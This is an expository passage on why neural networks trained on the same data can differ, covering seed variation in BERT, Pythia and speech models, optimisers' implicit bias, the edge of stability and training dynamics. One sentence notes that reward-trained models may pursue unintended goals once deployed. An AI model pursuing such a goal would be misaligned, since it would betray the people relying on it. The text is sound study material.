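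The medical results support the same conclusion, though with less data. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the small sample does not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment on skin conditions, most of the variation across skin types could have been sampling noise.

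Models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because they lower their training loss by relying on a feature that is misleading elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information about the diagnosis that may not be in the rest of the image, so a model needs them to reach the lowest possible loss. Copies trained from different seeds should then all have this fault. When copies differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, the better ones show that the same data and loss are compatible with better behaviour.

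### Fine-tuning the same language model many times

The best-known example of underspecification in language models is an experiment with BERT, which Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

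On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the one before. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, below the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

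The copies performed alike on some kinds of example. They were all nearly perfect where the shortcut gave the right answer. They also all failed on some sentences in the passive voice. No copy scored above 4 per cent on pairs such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers", so a new seed would probably not fix this failure.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. The copies that did relatively well on the stress test and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The seed seems to have determined which basin a copy ended up in.

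In a more recent example from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

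On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group on which the model performed worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Two companies that each tested only one run could therefore reach quite different conclusions about fairness. The spread also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter version (0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, over three seeds). Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

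### Pre-training from scratch

Repeating pre-training takes much more compute than repeating fine-tuning, so the most detailed comparisons use small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to the five existing runs of the smaller models in Pythia, a family of open language models. This gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the starting weights and the contents of each minibatch.

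Across the 50 runs, models of the same size improved at about the same steps and generally reached similar accuracy. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size. Their loss spiked suddenly and their scores dropped, long after statistics of their weights had started to look unusual.

Even so, models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. The team measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between models trained from different seeds settled at about 0.5. With four options and chance agreement of 25 per cent, this means that two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. These models are weak and must often be close to guessing, so stronger ones would probably agree more.

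Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds to track when runs become more alike, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. Runs start out similar because an untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. They become more similar until about step 256, as they learn how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they start to use context, their predictions diverge sharply. After that they slowly converge again.

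The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were becoming less alike. This is possible because two models that make the same large errors are more alike than two that make different small ones.

Runs of larger models converged faster in the last phase, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Runs ended up close together on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they began.

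Scale has a similar effect on some abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two Qwen2.5 language models, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, and hardly any scored near the overall average. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 per cent (chance level) or more. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25 per cent or higher.

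Differences between seeds are usually small but sometimes large. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on more than 3,000 combinations of a grammatical test and a training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more.

There is good evidence that larger models trained on the same data behave more alike on common inputs. It is less clear whether this holds for models as large as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in *PolyPythias*. Developers rarely train such large models twice. The speech results also suggest that copies of a larger model can still differ on inputs unlike the training data.

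### Similar behaviour with different internals

Models that behave alike may still work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Across nine runs of the smallest model with different seeds, the ability to separate the two meanings improved sharply at about the same point in training. In each run, an attention head also learned to link the noun strongly to the word before it, mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest link was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

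When Rivière and Trott switched off two heads in layer 3 of this model's main release, performance got worse. For the other seeds, they measured only how strongly the heads attended to each word, so it is likely but not certain that the heads in layer 4 do the same job.

Some apparent differences between models trained from different random seeds come only from weight symmetries. McCann compared nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia using a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. An autoencoder trained on one seed did worse on another seed's activations than a constant guess would. After McCann rotated the second seed's activations to align with the first's, the autoencoder did almost as well on them as on the seed it was trained on.

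Pythia models disagree too often on multiple-choice questions to support McCann's conclusion that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in different coordinates. A rotation of coordinates also cannot move an attention head from layer 3 to layer 4. In a much smaller transformer trained on brackets, McCann tried to use measurements on one copy to predict the effect of removing each part of another. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.52 to 0.69, well short of the 0.99 target.

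The overall organisation of a model seems more stable than the exact location of its parts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a model's attention heads respond to different kinds of token, and the maps for four seeds have very similar shapes. Directions in activation space can also correspond between different models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of 110 pairs of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used them to transfer directions, including one that affects whether a model refuses a request. How well this worked depended on the text used to fit the map. A researcher who finds a circuit in one model therefore has reason to look for something similar in a retrained copy, but can't assume that it will be in the same place or work in the same way.

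### What a held-out test can certify

A held-out test estimates how often a model is right on inputs from the same source as the test. If a model gets 5 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen examples wrong, its true error rate on such inputs is almost certainly between 4.4 and 5.6 per cent. This holds for any architecture, optimiser or internal computation, provided that nobody used the test examples to train or select the model.

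The guarantee covers only average performance, so it is weak evidence about rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a model that fails on every such input loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The guarantee also applies to only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the model with a new seed needs to run the stress tests again, even if the ordinary score has not changed.

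Small differences between models on a finite test set can also be due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of error rates between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all possible inputs of that kind. The runs that did best on one set of examples had almost no advantage on another. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

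A score on an ordinary test can't show what a model will do on kinds of input the test leaves out. Models trained with rewards, too, may do well in testing and then pursue an unintended goal in a new situation (goal misgeneralisation, covered in a later section). Stress tests cover more kinds of input, but they only show what the model does on the inputs they sample. Testing the functions above at x = 3 would rule out every value of k except 0, but x + k · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) would still pass, because it is right at 0, 1, 2 and 3 for any k, and it can give any output at 4, depending on k.

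## How the optimiser selects one solution among many

An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some low-loss solutions and not others, even though the loss function does not specify which ones. We can work out this bias exactly in a small linear model.

### Three solutions for one example

If the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, then every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. These pairs form a straight line through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5).

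If e is the output minus the target, the squared loss has a slope of 2e for w₁ and 4e for w₂. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁. Starting from (0, 0), the weights move in the direction (1, 2) until they reach the line of solutions at (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they move in the same direction and reach the line at (3.4, 0.8).

A sign-based update moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. From (0, 0), both weights rise equally and meet the line at (5/3, 5/3), as long as the steps shrink towards the end. This update is a simple stand-in for Adam, which follows the same path in this example if we ignore the small constant ε. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so Adam's m and √v are both twice as large for w₂, and their ratio, which sets the step, is the same for both weights.

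| Update rule | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 |
| Sign-based | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 |

The second model outputs 3.4 for the input (1, 0) because its first weight started at 3 and nothing in training pushed it down. The data and the loss alone don't explain this output.

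### Why gradient descent finds the nearest solution

Gradient descent behaves this way in any linear model with squared loss, however many examples there are. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by twice its error:

∇L = Σ 2(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each step therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. If training starts at w₀ and reaches zero loss at w\*, the total change, w\* − w₀, is also a weighted sum of training inputs.

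Now let w be any other weights with zero loss. Both w and w\* give the right answer on every example, so (w − w\*)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. This means that w − w\* is at right angles to every training input, and so to w\* − w₀. By Pythagoras,

|w − w₀|² = |w − w\*|² + |w\* − w₀|²

The term |w − w\*|² is positive, so w is further from the starting point than w\* is. Gradient descent therefore reaches the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, or the minimum-norm solution. In the example, (5, 0) has a squared length of 25 and (1, 2) has a squared length of 5. The proof also covers minibatches, because their gradients are sums of training inputs too.

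Suppose the model had a third input that was 0 in every training example. The slope for its weight would always be zero, so the weight would keep its starting value. If that input were nonzero after training, its effect on the output would depend entirely on the weight's random starting value.

The sign-based update also finds the smallest solution here, if size is measured by the largest weight. If neither weight is larger than m, then w₁ + 2w₂ is at most 3m. The sum must equal 5, so m must be at least 5/3, and the solution (5/3, 5/3) meets that limit. With several examples, the slopes can change sign during training, so the solution may not have exactly the smallest largest weight.

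The proof does not carry over to deep networks, where the gradient depends on the current weights in a more complicated way, but researchers have a looser argument for them. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, describe a popular view that a larger network has many more minima, so gradient descent is more likely to find one close to its starting weights. If the starting weights are small, the final weights will be small too. They point out that this bias depends on taking small local steps, and that an algorithm that jumped around the space of weights would not have it.

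### Classification and the margin

Classifiers need a different analysis because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Their direction can still converge, and for a linear classifier with two classes, the direction alone determines every prediction.

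In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) studied data that some linear classifier can label perfectly. They proved that gradient descent on such data approaches the weight direction that, for weights of a fixed length, gives the largest possible margin on the worst-placed training example. The hard-margin support vector machine, an older method, reaches the same solution by maximising the margin explicitly.

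This happens because examples with small margins come to dominate the gradient. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2. The slope of the logistic loss is about 2.3 times as steep for the first as for the second. When the weights are ten times larger, the margins are 10 and 20, and the slope is about 22,000 times as steep for the first as for the second. From then on, almost every change to the weights raises the smallest margins.

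Convergence is extremely slow. The length of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it. Soudry and colleagues suggest this helps explain why it can be worth continuing to train a classifier long after it gets every training example right.

"Weights of a fixed length" assumes a way of measuring length, and the relevant measure depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without the constant ε maximises the margin relative to the size of the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean length. If the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent from zero gives weights in the direction (1, 2) and Adam gives (1, 1). For a new input of (3, −2), the first classifier's output is negative and the second's is positive, so they put it in opposite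 classes.

Earlier work had concluded instead that Adam reaches the same margin as gradient descent if ε is positive. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed how both conclusions can be right. Adam divides by √v + ε, and ε is usually 0.00000001. While the gradients are much larger than ε, it has almost no effect and the updates are close to sign-based. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides by a nearly constant value, so it behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a different learning rate.

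The updates start to resemble gradient descent long before the classifier changes. If the learning rate falls with the square root of the number of steps, the updates change after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε), which is about 340 for the usual ε. The classifier changes after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, where 1/ε is 100 million, so a run of ordinary length could easily end first. Fan and Szepesvári also found that the late change can make accuracy on new examples better or worse, depending on the data.

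The solution Adam selects also depends on batch size. These results assume that Adam uses the whole dataset at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step instead converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin.

Muon, the newer rule that rescales each weight matrix's update as a whole, has a similar history. A matrix generally stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and an idealised version of Muon replaces the gradient with a matrix whose stretch factors all equal 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that this version maximises the margin relative to the weight matrix's largest stretch factor. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) studies Muon as programmers implement it, with five rounds of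 an approximate calculation and a stabilising constant of 0.0000001. It proves that this version ends up with the same margin as gradient descent when the learning rates are suitable.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single training example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent gives diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while idealised Muon gives equal weights. If you remove the stabilising constant but keep a fixed number of rounds, the weights can converge to a ratio between these two that maximises neither margin.

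All these theorems concern linear classifiers trained until the loss is close to zero. The loss in language-model pre-training never gets that low, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Still, the theorems show that an implicit bias can depend on details that developers would hardly think of as design choices, such as a constant added only to prevent division by zero.

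### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which solutions training can reach. Suppose the loss is ½λx², a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at x = 0. The slope is λx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If the curvature is above 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, and training diverges. The one-weight model at the start had a curvature of 8, which is why it diverged at learning rates above 2/8 = 0.25.

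The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness often rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered around that value for the rest of training. They called this the edge of stability. Training still worked, though one might expect it to require a sharpness below 2/η. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws that they expect a theory of deep learning to build on.

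Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. The sharpness reached that limit at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, each swing larger than the last, and the loss rose. But before training could diverge, the sharpness fell below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated, while the loss fell over the long term.

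A loss with two parameters shows why the sharpness falls. Let the loss be ½yx², so that y is the curvature in the x direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Suppose training starts just above it, at y = 21 and x = 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y, so x goes to −1.1, then to 1.2, swinging further each time. Each step also lowers y by 0.05x², which is positive whatever the sign of x, so y keeps falling. After ten steps y is below 20. By then x has grown to about 1.8 and the loss has tripled, but the swings shrink from then on.

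In a real network, the sharpness also rises again, for reasons nobody has fully explained. We can imitate this rise by adding −2y to the loss, which raises y by 0.2 per step. Swings in x lower y by 0.05x² per step, so the two effects balance when x² averages 4.

Cohen and colleagues turned this balance into a method of prediction. They leave out the individual swings and model the average path of the weights with an equation they call a central flow:

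dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

Here S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the path just follows the gradient. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, only one value of σ² stops it from rising further, and the equation uses that value. The full version allows for swings in several directions at once.

The central flow predicts the average path of the weights, the smoothed loss curve, and the size of the swings in each direction. Cohen and colleagues tested these predictions on six kinds of network, including a small transformer, and found them mostly accurate. A version for RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of gradients, also worked. When they removed the sharpness term from that version, the simulated weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and training slowed.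 The swings therefore seem to help RMSProp train faster.

According to the central flow, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also excludes every region where the sharpness is above 2/η. For the earlier model f(x) = uvx, trained on the input 2 with target 6, the sharpness at a solution is 8(u² + v²), which is 80 for weights of 1 and 3 but 290 for weights of 0.5 and 6. At a learning rate of 0.01, 2/η is 200, so gradient descent could settle at the first pair but not at the second.

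But both pairs compute f(x) = 3x. In this model the learning rate affects which weights training finds but not the function they compute, so a preference for low sharpness does not by itself explain what a network outputs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicts a penalty on sharpness but not how that penalty affects what the network learns.

Cohen and colleagues derived the theory informally and tested it only on small networks, without minibatches or momentum. Its predictions get worse at high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with ReLU neurons. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow more systematically, by separating the fast swings from the slow drift. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative that also reproduces the individual spikes in the loss.

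It is also unclear how far the 2/η limit applies to other optimisers. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that some training runs exceed it, by amounts that depend on the optimiser, and argues for measuring the curvature along the optimiser's update. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the usual pattern disappears with Muon, and the researchers do not yet know what keeps its training stable.

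### Comparing optimisers on real networks

If different optimisers reach different solutions, networks trained with them should differ even when their scores match. Pascanu and colleagues looked for such differences in small networks trained on handwritten digits, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, which accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. With each optimiser, the networks started from the same weights and learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently.

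After training on all three tasks, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest accuracy across them because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their activations also varied in fewer directions. In a second test, the networks saw the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. By the end, a network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while one trained with Shampoo kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues describe these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a tested method.

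One update rule is designed to produce a particular kind of solution. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size, so small weights hardly change. In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, suppose both weights start at 0.01 and each step is multiplied by the weight's size. The final weights are about 0.16 and 2.42, so the model's output depends almost entirely on the second input, and its output for (1, 0) is about 0.16.

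One objection is that a developer could get the same result by changing the model instead of the optimiser. For example, if each weight is written as a power of another number, plain gradient descent on that number has much the same effect. Pascanu and colleagues agree, but reply that changing the optimiser is sometimes easier, particularly when fine-tuning a model whose architecture is already fixed. The objection does mean that implicit bias depends on both the optimiser and the architecture.

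In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They trained four kinds of network with each of SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much S&P 500 share prices would fluctuate the next day, and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations. Most of the twelve combinations had errors too close to tell apart.

To see whether the networks had nevertheless learned different functions, the team trained pairs from identical starting weights, on the same data in the same order, changing only the optimiser and its settings. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the two networks' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with a single optimiser. The exception was the comparison between a transformer trained with Adam and one trained with Muon. The gap between forecasts was 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while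 the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent.

Networks trained with different optimisers also relied on different parts of the past. One type of recurrent network depended mainly on recent days when trained with Adam, and more on the middle of its 100-day window when trained with Muon. These differences would matter to an investor, because two networks gave portfolios with nearly the same return for their risk, but one required about 55 per cent more trading.

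This is good evidence that the choice of optimiser can change the function a network learns, but the task makes such a change especially likely. Share prices are so noisy that simple linear formulas did as well as the networks, which means many different functions can have the same error. The team also tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each optimiser, so the update rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

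A further test links these results to the edge of stability. The team took a simple network trained with SGD and continued training at a tenth of the original learning rate. The sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. If the network had settled at a minimum, the sharpness should have stayed the same, so the original learning rate had been keeping the network out of sharper regions with lower loss. The effect was less clear in networks trained with Adam and Muon.

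Optimisers can also differ in how far apart their solutions lie and how high the loss is between them. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on handwritten digits with SGD and with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. When they stopped each run at its best test loss, the two methods did about equally well, but the quasi-Newton solutions were further apart than the SGD solutions and had higher loss between them. With longer training, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training losses than SGD, but the resulting weights did worse on new images.

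### The preference for simple functions

If training favours simple functions, as many researchers think, part of the selection happens before the optimiser takes its first step, because randomly chosen weights produce some functions more often than others.

Randomly chosen weights can produce some functions more often than others. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw each weight independently, with positive and negative values equally likely, both are negative a quarter of the time and the neuron always outputs 0. Both are positive another quarter of the time, and it outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. No choice of weights makes it output 1 exactly when the inputs differ. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that deep networks have a similar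 imbalance, which favours simple functions.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. They used functions that take seven bits and output one. Each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, and they measured its complexity by how far a standard method could compress that list. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which functions the network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

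They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing on the other half. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues showed that this is more than a correlation by weakening the bias. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function, larger random starting weights make complex functions more likely. Networks started this way still fit the training data perfectly but did considerably worse on simple targets. The weakened bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows exponentially with complexity. Larger starting weights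 also led to more errors on two standard sets of images.

The optimiser seems to matter less in these experiments than in the comparisons above. Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the functions that SGD reached from how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how well such functions fit the data. They think that tuning the optimiser has second-order effects, which matter for getting the best performance but not for explaining why networks generalise at all. This is compatible with the financial results, where the networks had almost the same error but differed in ways that the error did not measure.

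The claim that networks prefer simple functions is less useful for predicting what a particular network will do, partly because what counts as simple depends on the architecture. The size of the starting weights made hardly any difference to the bias towards simple functions with ReLU neurons, unlike with tanh. Gradient descent also fails to learn parity when the hidden subset of inputs is large, even though parity takes only one sentence to describe.

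Which solution is simplest also depends on how we measure simplicity. In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the simplest weights are (0, 2.5) if we count the inputs used, (1, 2) if we add up the squared weights, and (5/3, 5/3) if we look at the largest weight. For the input (1, 0), these weights give outputs of 0, 1 and 1.67, and we could not choose between them if we knew only that training favours a simple solution.

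Finally, the simple rule may be the wrong one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data have a simple structure, and probably does harm if they are closer to random. Even on structured data, Mingard and colleagues found that the function a network reached most often across 1,000 random starts was typically simpler than the target. The BERT models' shortcut is a similar case, because matching words is simpler than working out who did what to whom and fits most of the training examples.

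## How abilities form during training

A network learns some patterns in its data much earlier than others, so its final abilities depend partly on that order and on when training stops. We can work out the order exactly for one simple kind of network.

### A network with an exact solution

The model f(x) = w₂w₁x has two layers with one weight each and no nonlinear function between them. Suppose the correct output is always s times the input, so s measures the strength of the pattern to be learned. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the average loss is ½(s − u)², where u = w₁w₂.

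The slope for w₁ is −w₂(s − u), and the slope for w₂ is −w₁(s − u). With a very small learning rate, we can treat training as continuous and write u' for the rate at which u changes. The product rule gives

u' = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u)

If the weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, so each square is u itself:

u' = 2u(s − u)

u barely grows while it is small, grows fastest at s/2, and slows down as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches s/2 at time log((s − u₀)/u₀) / (2s). The table gives the times for a strong pattern and a weak one, with u starting at 0.001.

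| Share of s reached | Time for s = 4 | Time for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 |

Suppose a network learns both patterns at once, each with its own pair of weights. When it has learned 90 per cent of the strong pattern, it has learned only 1.4 per cent of the weak one. The combined loss starts at 8.5 and drops suddenly, nearly levels off (0.49 at time 1.5, 0.45 at time 2), then drops suddenly again, although the training rule never changes.

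The order comes from having two layers. A model with a single weight u follows u' = s − u, and it reaches half of s at time 0.69 whether s is 4 or 1. With two layers, each weight multiplies the other's slope, so a partly learned pattern speeds up its own learning. Smaller starting weights strengthen this effect. If u starts at 0.000001, the two-layer model reaches half of s at time 1.90 when s is 4 and at time 6.91 when s is 1.

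Larger linear networks have a matrix of weights in each layer. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of these networks can still split into separate equations of this kind, one for each pattern linking inputs to outputs, if the starting weights are specially aligned and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Later work found that extra layers, noisier minibatches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn strong patterns first. Nonlinear networks often behave similarly and learn simpler functions before more complex ones, though researchers can solve their training exactly only in special cases.

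If a developer stopped training the two-pattern network at time 2, it would have learned almost all of the strong pattern and 5 per cent of the weak one. A study of the finished weights would show that the model nearly ignores the weak pattern, and the cause would be that training ended too soon.

### Why training is hard to foresee

Nobody can write down a table like the one above for a realistic network. Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for our poor understanding of how a network's weights change during training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, they compare training with complex natural systems and attribute the opacity to feedback, sensitivity to starting conditions, and dependence on the data.

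Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with a formula from population biology, in which a population of x this year becomes 4x(1 − x) next year. Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.53 and 0.996 after ten years. In neural networks, they argue, the recipe for drawing the starting weights matters more than the exact weights drawn. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully with starting weights from one bell curve but failed with weights from one of a different width. In another, the choice of recipe changed the test error by as much as 12 percentage points. The exact draw may matter more than they suggest, at least on unusual inputs. The 100 copies of BERT described earlier all used the same recipe and still differed enormously on the stress test, though their seeds also changed the order of the data.

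Feedback arises because each weight's slope depends on the other weights, and every update therefore changes the slopes for the next one. Researchers can rarely solve the resulting equations, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, some of which other teams have failed to reproduce. But some equations with feedback can be solved exactly, including the one for w₁ and w₂, which affect each other's slopes at every step.

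Both the content and the order of the training data affect what a model learns. In a 2009 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied ones. Its performance on new images depended on when the switch came. Stein and Raidl also cite a case in which an invisible change to one training image flipped a model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

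Even a researcher with a complete description of a training run lacks what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to predict roughly what will happen without doing the whole calculation, and to bring about a chosen result. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without the properties that cause it would learn in a fundamentally different way. For example, a network that did not depend on its data could not learn from them.

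Some aspects of training could still be predictable even if the properties are unavoidable, as they may well be. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, yet its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser description of training might be promising.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to build a theory that describes averages over many weights and examples, as statistical physics describes averages over many molecules. They call it learning mechanics and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

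Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as the linear one above. They can also solve networks whose weights move so little during training that the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. Training then works like linear regression, and researchers can predict the network's accuracy on new examples.

Networks also become simpler in certain limits, especially when their layers are infinitely wide. There are two main regimes, depending on how the network's output is scaled. In the "lazy" regime, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" regime, the weights move substantially and the hidden units adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiply its output by 0.1, its neurons grow and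 cluster around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls but the neurons hardly move, so researchers looking for newly formed internal features would find them only in the network scaled by 0.1.

A few simple laws hold for measurements of whole networks. One is the edge of stability, and another is the scaling law, which says that test loss falls as a power of the amount of compute, data or parameters. If the exponent for compute were 0.1, using ten times the compute would multiply the loss by about 0.79.

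The fourth line of evidence concerns training settings. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the minibatch size and takes half as many steps, SGD follows nearly the same path. Researchers have also used theory to find a way of scaling a network's weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate stays almost constant as the network gets wider. Developers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

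Different networks often end up alike. Simon and colleagues show image generators with different architectures producing nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They add that how similar networks' internal activations appear can depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

These successes are narrow. No current theory can reliably predict a scaling law's exponent from the data and architecture. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity that explains how objects fall on Earth also explains the Moon's orbit.

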